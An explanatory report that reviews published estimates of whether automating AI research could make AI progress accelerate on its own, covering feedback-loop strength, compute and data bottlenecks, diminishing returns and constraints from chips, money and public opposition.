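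Economists describe such relationships with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that results from a 1% change in an input. When the output is a power of the input, the elasticity equals the exponent. A square root is a power of ½, so raising A by 1% here raises the yearly improvement by about half a percent. With R fixed, growth would speed up only if this elasticity were above one. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that estimates it at well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms have also found that it doesn't exceed one without some extra source of feedback.

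### The loop through AI

AI can provide that feedback. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, that model adds to research effort, and the extra effort leads to better algorithms.

If a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and each 1% rise in capability raises research effort by 0.3%, then a 1% rise in efficiency raises research effort by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6%. In general, if efficiency is A, capability is Aᵃ, and research effort is capability to the power b, then research effort is (Aᵃ)ᵇ = Aᵃᵇ. The elasticities along a loop therefore multiply, so a low elasticity at any step lowers the product. If a very capable model contributed nothing to research, b and the product would both be zero.

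To close the loop, the model needs the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. It is 1 in the square-root example. The strength of the whole loop is then

loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

The table applies this to the square-root example, with no growth in staff or chips.

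| Loop strength | Growth rate when A = 1 | When A = 4 | When A = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help from AI) | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 71% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 141% | 200% |

If the loop strength is below one, AI slows the decline in the pace of progress but doesn't prevent it. At exactly one, growth is steady. Above one, each improvement does more than enough to produce the next, so the pace keeps rising. With a loop strength of 1.5, efficiency in this example would become infinite after four years, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration before then.

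Cunningham and colleagues also express the condition in terms of a total elasticity, which is easy to confuse with loop strength. The total elasticity measures how the yearly improvement responds to efficiency through all routes combined, including the direct effect of earlier discoveries. In the example, the direct effect is 0.5 and research effort also enters as a square root, so a loop strength of 0.56 gives a total elasticity of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.78. If ideas got harder to find much faster, with a direct effect of −1, the same loop strength would give a total elasticity of −1 + 2 × 0.56 = 0.12.

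The general rule, for any direct effect d below one, is

total elasticity = d + (1 − d) × loop strength

If loop strength is 1, the right-hand side equals 1 for any value of d. The two quantities therefore cross 1 at the same point, although they can differ widely elsewhere.

### Putting in the numbers

Cunningham and colleagues use a shortcut to estimate the return to research. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for years, the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff at the leading developers has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has also tripled each year. With growth rates measured in natural logarithms, the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

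The estimate of how much capability rises with efficiency comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Comparing models trained with different amounts of compute gives an elasticity of about 6.5, on a scale where each additional point on the index multiplies capability by e, or about 2.7. If better algorithms help a model as much as an equivalent increase in training compute, doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points, to the index.

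Only the response of research effort to capability is missing, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence for it. They therefore worked out how large it would have to be:

1 × required response × 6.5 = 1, so required response = 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15

For research to keep accelerating on its own, each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. Gaining a point takes roughly a 15% improvement in algorithms, which requires 15% more research effort if the return on effort is 1. The better model has to supply that extra effort itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research 15% more productive.

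To estimate the actual response, they took the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's research staff reported in the March 2026 poll. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. If uplift went from nothing to fourfold over those 16 points, then

response per point = ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9%

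loop strength = 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

This is probably an overestimate. Anthropic itself thinks the fourfold figure is too high, and the figure covers only people's work, which is just part of research effort. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. If people's work made up a third of research effort and AI left the rest unchanged, the loop strength would be about 0.19. The calculation also combines a poll about Mythos Preview with the score of a different model.

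A loop strength of 0.56 would still make a large difference to a company that keeps adding staff and chips. An initial 1% gain in efficiency brings another 0.56%, which brings another 0.31%, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. In the long run, efficiency would grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would with the same staff and chips but no AI. METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold. The effect grows very quickly near the threshold, and a loop strength of 0.9 would make progress ten times as fast.

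### How firm is the answer?

The estimate of algorithmic progress matters as much as the uplift. Ho and colleagues' figure of threefold a year covers only pretraining. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year for the whole process of building a model, and Ho estimates tenfold for the same process in a 2026 article. METR's survey of technical workers gives lower uplift figures, from 1.4 to 2. The next table shows the loop strength recalculated for each combination of progress and uplift estimates, with the other numbers unchanged.

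| Uplift over 16 points | Efficiency grows 3x a year | 3.5x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 2x | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 4x | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination is above one. To reach the threshold, AI would have to make researchers about twelve times as productive over those 16 points if algorithms improve threefold a year, or 3.2 times as productive if they improve tenfold.

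However, the tenfold estimate doesn't fit well with the elasticity of 6.5. Together they imply that better algorithms add 15 points a year to the index. Training compute, which has been growing four- to fivefold a year, would add another 9 or 10. But Anthropic's models gained only about 15 points a year in total before October 2025. For tenfold progress to match that, the elasticity would have to be about 4, and even a fourfold uplift would then give a loop strength of only about 0.7. Threefold progress fits much better, since it implies 16 to 18 points a year in total.

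The growth of research effort is also uncertain, because developers don't publish how much of their research budget they spend on running AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, then either efficiency is also growing faster or the return to research is below 1.

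### Why the loop is probably getting stronger

The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising. They point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which still couldn't do any useful research.

The response may have been much stronger over the later points than it was on average. If uplift reached only 1.4 over the first 8 of the 16 points and then rose to 4 over the last 8, the response over those last 8 would be ln(4 ÷ 1.4) ÷ 8, or about 13% per point, and the loop strength would be 0.85. The loop would then already be close to sustaining itself, with the same poll result. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell these cases apart, which is the main weakness of the calculation.

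How developers spend their money offers another way to estimate the response. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input shows roughly how much research depends on that input. Cunningham and colleagues use this to write the response as

response per point = value of one point, in extra copies × share of research spending on running AI

Research from 2023 suggests that making a model one point better is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of it, though that research used much weaker models and may be badly out of date. At the higher value, the response reaches the 15% threshold only when a company spends about half of its research budget on running AI. At the lower value, spending the entire budget on running AI would barely reach it. Developers probably still spend far more on salaries and experiments, so by this method they are well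 short of the threshold, but OpenAI's hundredfold increase brings it much closer.

Even past the threshold, the acceleration could be short, because the elasticities can fall again. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

### If AI did all the research

Other estimates don't depend on how much AI helps with research today. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) assume that AI already does all the research and that the supply of chips never grows. Doubling the quality of the software then doubles the amount of research labour, for instance because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The two responses in the loop multiply to 1, so only the return to research, which they call r, still matters. These assumptions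 explain much of why they reach a more dramatic conclusion than Cunningham and colleagues from similar data.

The value of r determines how long each doubling takes compared with the one before. If r is 0.7, each doubling of software requires 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 doublings of all the research ever done, so the total has to grow by a factor of 2.7. Each doubling therefore takes 2.7 times as much work as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it lasts about 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress would keep slowing, but software would still become about 30 times better in under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

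Rising difficulty doesn't by itself keep r below one. In Thorstad's example of computer chips, capacity doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, which gives an r of about 5. Chip research became much less productive per researcher, but progress could still have accelerated if better chips had supplied the additional researchers.

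For AI software, Eth and Davidson compare the growth in efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a system at a fixed level of accuracy fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, and their estimates of r range from 1 to 4.

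Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, settled on a median of 1.2 after a series of adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other methods improve models after pretraining | 4 |
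| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get ever larger machines, with new easy gains at each size | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. The adjustments are sensible, but most involve guesswork, and some strongly affect the median. Without the doubling for more capable models, the final estimate would be about 0.6, and research would slow down after automation. They based that doubling more on small machine-learning experiments than on studies of human productivity, which suggested an even larger increase.

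### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden also estimated how much progress could happen in a year, which matters to anyone trying to keep up with it. They define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which means 900 times as much research labour.

Having 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, would not make progress 900 times faster, because their experiments would have to share the same chips and researchers working in parallel would duplicate one another's work. In Davidson and Houlden's simplest calculation, the faster thinking speeds up software progress by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, and the extra researchers multiply that by 2.8, for a total of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers implied figures between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from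 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

The model's last input is how much better software could get. They guess that training a fully automated researcher might take 10²⁸ operations, about 10,000 times as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. People also learn from limited and poorly chosen information, so an ideal method might do much better than the brain. Altogether, they allow for 6 to 16 further tenfold improvements, or 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates, and describe this as their most uncertain number.

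Combining the ranges in a large number of simulations gave the following chances:

| Amount of AI progress, at recent rates | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

The first version of ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic. In this scenario, AI would make a similar amount of progress starting from systems that already match human researchers.

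Much of this would happen even if progress never accelerated after the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from better software and half from more compute. Their median estimate is that the initial jump makes software progress eight times as fast, so a year at that constant pace would bring about four years' worth of overall progress. As software approaches its limits, r falls steadily. If it starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of the distance to those limits, and progress then begins to slow. Making ten years of progress in one year would require a larger initial jump, or returns that stay high for much longer.

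Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact percentages. Holding chips constant makes its estimates conservative. But the model assumes the company never pauses to understand its new systems, check that they are safe or assess its legal risks, so the percentages describe what the technology might allow rather than what a careful company would do.

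### More AI researchers or better ones

These models treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of less capable ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute).

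AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both have to improve quickly enough. If AI needs less computing power to run but can't take on new tasks, the remaining human work slows everything down. If it takes on new tasks but needs as much computing power as before, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more work. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and progress accelerates only if both are above one.

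To estimate efficiency, Tadepalli looks mainly at how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen, and combines this with estimates from training. By this measure, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew 2.4-fold. The return is the ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates, 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07.

The estimate for capability relies on METR's time horizons. From the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people had to do half of all research, one doubling would reduce their share to 20%, and a second would reduce it to 8%. The estimated return is 3.45 after excluding the part of the trend that came from larger training runs.

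The capability figure is probably too favourable. It is based on the assumptions that research tasks resemble METR's software tasks and that whether AI can do a task depends only on how long the task takes. Agents with longer time horizons on tasks with clear answers may still make the kind of poor decisions that caused the agents to fail in the shadow evaluations.

Even so, efficiency seems the more likely obstacle. It had the lower return in 80% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations, which drew each input at random from the range of published estimates. Both returns were above one in 49% of the simulations, although Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. That share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Reliably measuring how quickly developers are making their models cheaper to run would therefore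 reduce the uncertainty more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

Other published estimates of the return don't settle the question either. Tadepalli lists central values from 0.83, based on computer chess, to 1.89, based on language models. All of them also extrapolate from a period when research effort grew gradually. If automation made effort grow far more suddenly, the difficulty of dividing work among so many researchers could matter much more, as Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out.

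### Loops through chips and the wider economy

The supply of chips would not stay fixed, because better AI could help design chips and companies that earn more from AI can buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds both effects to a model of the whole economy. In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if none of them could do so alone.

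Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, that automating 13% of the tasks in every sector would be enough to reach the threshold in this model. Each dollar spent on running AI would then eventually return more than a dollar of output, some of which could pay for more AI. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth. Chip research matters most because it has had unusually good returns. Automating a task there moves the economy about ten times as far toward the threshold as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods and services.

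In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automated software research combined with 5% automation elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years. But the 13% figure assumes that a shortage of human work in some tasks never holds back the rest. They consider such bottlenecks important, and argue only that automating new tasks fast enough could overcome them. They add that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth. The result is best read as showing that growth could keep accelerating even if the software feedback loop isn't strong enough on its own.

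There is little sign of the economy-wide loop so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. The loop would remain weak if AI became much better at optimising algorithms but not at other paid work.

A similar loop is already running within individual AI companies, where better models bring in revenue that buys chips for the next ones. In the version of the model with economic loops, the strengths of the loops are added together. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the others need to contribute 0.44 to bring the total to one. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If better models caused all of that growth, and models improve by 15 points a year on the index, each point would raise revenue by about 7%. If spending on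 training compute rose in proportion, this loop would have a strength of 0.07 × 6.5, or nearly 0.5, which would take the total just past one.

That calculation is generous, because companies also gain customers as people get used to AI, and it still relies on the fourfold uplift. If every developer expanded this way at once, chip prices would rise. Developers' budgets still come largely from investors, so for now the loop depends on both what AI earns and what investors expect it to earn.

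## What could slow or stop the acceleration?

Most estimates of the feedback loop treat its strength as roughly constant, at least for a while. The loop would weaken if AI research ran short of something that more AI labour can't supply, such as chips, training data or easy improvements. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation could overcome such limits, but they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes indirect, and they found hardly any data on some of the limits.

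### Too few chips for experiments

If automation gave a company a thousand times as many ideas but no more chips to test them on, most of the ideas would have to wait.

Developers already spend far more compute on research than on the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that only about 10% of that paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and other research. Final runs also took a small share at two Chinese companies, MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%). OpenAI's research spending was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

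These figures show that developers think experiments are worth paying for, but there could still be substitutes for experiments. A company with plenty of chips and few researchers would run a lot of experiments either way. With more researchers, it might design each experiment better and need fewer of them.

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits research effort however much labour is added. The table shows how much research effort grows when a company adds AI researchers but no chips, assuming labour and chips start with equal weight.

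| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3x | 266x | No ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so they looked at how far the companies shifted from labour to compute. Their estimate was 2.58, which means the two are good substitutes. This implies that when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, the companies gave each employee about six times as much compute.

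They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments as large as the company's best model, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of large experiments grew too.

The same behaviour can make compute and labour look like either substitutes or complements. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay the same, and a company gives each employee six times as much compute. It has shifted heavily towards the input that became cheaper, so compute and labour look like substitutes. But suppose its best model now also takes six times as much compute to train. Each employee can still run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs three times as much (6 × ½). The company has not replaced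 these more expensive experiments with labour, so experiments and labour look like complements.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This meant, in effect, that the number of large experiments never changed, an assumption they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing in a different way.

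The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work in full-size models. If researchers can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. But that gain would come only once. To make further gains with the same chips, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from small experiments.

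Automated researchers could also choose experiments better. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) points out that the value of careful thought depends on how ideas relate to one another. If the results of testing ideas were completely random, nobody could predict which ones would work, and researchers could only test more of them. If there is a pattern, each test helps a good researcher decide what to test next. Models can already predict many experimental results better than a naive guess, so AI research must have some pattern to exploit.

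Claude Opus 5.5 matched human experts with 2.3 times less chip time in the TasteVal tests. Jaffe and Sherburn had it run one experiment at a time on one chip, so it took less time on the same hardware. A company might not get the same result from half as many chips, because running more experiments side by side gives researchers fewer chances to learn from one before designing the next.

AI models also waste chip time. In *ComputeWise* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, eight models from leading developers spent only 52% of their chip time on work needed for the answer. Eliminating all the waste would nearly double the useful work from the same chips, but this would be a one-time gain.

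A shortage of chips may not yet be limiting many research agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that much more powerful chips did not improve the papers written by OpenAI's Codex, whose average review score fell slightly from 4.51 to 4.26. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), most agents did worse when they could decide how to divide a compute budget among experiments, including Claude Opus 4.6, even though it used a lot of compute. By contrast, the agents in *AIRA_2* (2026), which search for better solutions to machine-learning competitions, ran about eight times as many experiments with eight chips as with one. More chips help when it is already clear what an agent should search for, so the supply of chips will probably matter more as models' research judgement improves.

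Some experiments also take a long time no matter how many researchers work on them. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. If a company had to train every new generation from scratch, one after another, it could produce at most four a year. It might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining, or by shortening the runs with more efficient methods, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

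### Ideas that pay off only in large models

An idea that looks modest in a small experiment can be valuable in a large one. The transformer is the best-documented case. It replaced the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of both. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the trend continues, the transformer's advantage would be 352-fold at the scale of notable models in 2023.

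Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed newer improvements from a small transformer, one at a time, and found that most had increased efficiency by less than a factor of two. At small scale, all the gains they measured or found in other studies came to less than a hundredfold. At 2023 scale, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both changes increase efficiency more in larger training runs.

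Much of the apparently steady flow of discoveries may therefore come from more computing power. The transformer dates from 2017, but larger training runs made it more valuable every year, and the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress counts this as new progress. This part of the progress would stop if training runs stopped growing. New ideas that become more valuable with scale would also be hard to find, because they might look no better than the transformer in a small test.

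The feedback loop looks weaker if pretraining efficiency has grown more slowly than the earlier calculation assumed. Gundlach and colleagues, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Using 2.5 instead of 3 in the earlier calculation lowers the loop strength from 0.56 to 0.47, and using 1.5 lowers it to 0.21.

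But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so the 352-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The study also covers progress only up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of it. And a company whose chip supply stopped growing would still have its existing enormous clusters, so it could use any idea that works at that scale. It could search for such ideas with fairly little compute by testing each one at several small sizes to see whether its advantage grows, which is how Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's advantage.

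### Better data instead of better algorithms

Forecasters often credit algorithms with all the progress that larger computing budgets can't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that much of this progress comes from better training data. The Chinese model Qwen3 uses almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge thinks this is almost entirely because its data is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks that developers test. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho likewise calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because it includes better data.

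If this is right, researchers who think faster may not be enough. Developers now pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and model answers. They also buy copies of websites and other software for agents to practise on. Millidge doubts that covering human knowledge one skill at a time could suddenly lead to superintelligence, because that process would be slow and extremely expensive. He says his experience makes him fairly sure of the overall argument, but he offers little detailed evidence.

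He did suggest training old and new model designs on old and new data to see which made more difference. Patel and Han ran a small version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), using public designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale they tried, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7.

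This supports Millidge, but Patel and Han don't conclude that work on model design was unimportant. Many design changes made it possible to train much larger models without the process breaking down, which a test on small models can't show. Careful selection of data may also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from a lot of mediocre text. Patel and Han also used only fairly easy tests. Most of the newer collections of text are better selections from the same web pages, and a developer can improve its selection only so far before it needs new text. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028.

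The best reply is that improving data is also research, and AI can do some of it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Patel and Han that many past improvements came from steps an automated researcher could simply try, such as training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. In mathematics and programming, verifiable rewards also let models learn from their own attempts.

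But the reply applies better to some subjects than to others. An AI system can find out within minutes whether a change made some code faster, whereas a biologist's experiment may take months and give an ambiguous result. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make progress uneven than to stop AI from improving at AI research.

### When the easy improvements run out

Agents could also run out of improvements they can find. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but, unlike the person, can't reach the top of the tree.

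Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements. An agent can find only 40 of them, but each week it finds half of those it has left. A person can find all 100, but finds only a tenth of the remainder each week. After one week, the agent has found 20 and the person 10. After five weeks, the agent has found nearly 39 and the person 41. Adding a second copy of the agent would only mean reaching the limit of 40 sooner.

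In most models of automated research, better AI permanently speeds up progress, but in this one each new agent causes a jump, and then progress returns to the pace of human work until a better agent arrives. Cunningham and Shetty point out that the jumps would probably be hard to tell apart in practice, because developers release models often and people's discoveries create new work for agents.

By spring 2026, contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 in 77 record-breaking steps, but they credited AI systems with helping on only four recent records. Two of the AI contributions saved about 1.2% and 0.9% of the time, mostly by using the hardware better. Muon, a method of adjusting a model's weights that people developed during the contest, saved 21%, and several companies now use it to train very large models. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimated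 that an agent could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to a well-studied program before stalling.

Agents that fine-tune models show a similar pattern. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent working on school mathematics problems made about 90% of its gains in the first half of its budget, and the second half added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agent used additional budget to refine its initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one.

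These results mostly describe what a given model can do, and models have improved a lot since the spring. An agent with better judgement might recognise that its strategy has failed, and a more capable one might discover something like Muon. Cunningham and Shetty accept that the process could still become self-sustaining. If ability is measured by time horizon, each doubling would have to produce more than one doubling in the next generation. Whether that happens depends on how many improvements are just beyond what each model can find.

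### Growth spurts

Even if agents never run out of improvements in one part of AI development, they may do little to improve another. Suppose a model depends on two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them.

| | Start | After one halving | After two | After three | If the first cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process that AI improves | $50m | $25m | $12.5m | $6.25m | $0 |
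| Process that it doesn't | $50m | $50m | $50m | $50m | $50m |
| Total | $100m | $75m | $62.5m | $56.25m | $50m |

If one process accounts for half the cost of making a model, halving the cost of that process cuts the total by a factor of 1.33. A second halving cuts it by a further factor of 1.2, and a third by only 1.11. Even eliminating the cost of that process would only halve the original total. Amdahl's law therefore limits savings in the cost of making a model, just as it limits savings in a researcher's time.

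Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in growth spurts for this reason. They write the example in terms of efficiency:

1 ÷ overall efficiency = 1 ÷ efficiency of the first process + 1 ÷ efficiency of the second

The feedback loop can be strong enough to sustain itself when the two processes have similar costs. As the second process comes to account for most of the cost, each improvement to the first adds less to the model, and the loop weakens. Someone who measured the loop early on might think an intelligence explosion had begun.

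The first process is likely to be something that takes little compute to test, such as making a finished model run faster or finding better ways to prompt it. Changes to a network's architecture take much more compute to test, because they may need a large training run. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on how many of the tasks it performs, how well it performs them and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

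But once the second process accounts for nearly all the cost, a company has a strong reason to assign its people and agents to improving it, and if the agents can help, another spurt begins. Progress would permanently stop accelerating only if AI could not improve some necessary process, or if that process was already close to its physical limit.

### Fast progress in narrow skills

AI could also speed up its own development without getting much better at other work, because the feedback loop depends only on the skills that improve AI software. Cunningham and colleagues call these skills "narrow" and use "broad" for the skills that matter to the wider economy.

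Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in 12 months, then again in six, and again in three. Narrow skills double each time. Broad skills rise by 40% with the first doubling, 15% with the second and 5% with the third, because they increasingly depend on data that programming can't provide. The yearly growth rate of broad skills therefore falls from 40% to 32% and then 22%. AI research would be accelerating, but a nurse or a teacher would see AI improve more slowly than before.

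*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* attributes the lag in other skills mainly to developers' priorities, and therefore expects those skills to improve abruptly once developers have automated AI research. This seems likely for skills like bookkeeping, where much of the data already exists, but is less likely for skills that a model has to learn from slow experiments or rare events.

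Chan and colleagues note that uneven progress could give society more time to prepare, but narrow skills can be dangerous on their own. Programming is closely related to hacking, so AI might become superhuman at hacking long before it is superhuman at most other things. A country with a modest lead in AI could then gain a decisive advantage in cyberspace. There might be little economic warning, because output and employment could still look normal.

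A narrow acceleration could also quickly become a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that only optimises AI software, but might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples or to keep learning while people use them. A model with that ability could learn a new job from a few weeks of experience, as a person does, and the shortage of data that had held back broad skills would matter much less.

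### Power, money and public opposition

Although self-sustaining acceleration by definition doesn't need more chips, a shortage of chips for experiments might hold it back, and then it would matter how long developers can keep adding them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing power has recently grown about fourfold a year. The data centres it uses could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier, and the company expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027.

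Spending may be a tighter constraint than electricity. Joel Becker of METR suggested in a talk summarised by AI Engineer that physical limits may be manageable until 2030, but that even large companies and governments can't keep increasing their spending indefinitely. Yearly investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, or almost 1% of the world's output.

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far increased their computing power faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Together they used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their computing power keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, they will be using about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's total supply. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require total investment to more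 than double every year, which would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop, because even constant spending would keep adding newer, better chips for years.

Public opposition to data centres is a growing obstacle in the United States. Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026, according to *Economist* figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over three years. That is small compared with total investment, and developers can often build elsewhere, but a long series of cancellations could still slow the supply of chips. Governments could also slow the process deliberately.

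### Which limits would cap the speed-up?

As long as better models kept arriving, the apple-picking limit would delay the acceleration but not stop it. The same is probably true of long training runs and the cost of expert data, since developers have some ways around both. Local opposition or a shortage of money or electricity would slow the growth of computing power, but would not take away the chips already in use.

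A necessary process that AI couldn't improve would be a true cap on the acceleration. A fixed supply of chips would also be a cap if experiments and labour turn out to be complements and researchers can't keep learning more from small experiments. In that case, a delay in building data centres would temporarily cap research, because more AI researchers couldn't make up for the missing chips. A chip shortage would similarly limit research on ideas that work only at larger scales. Slow collection of real-world data could cap progress in broad skills even while AI research itself continued to accelerate.

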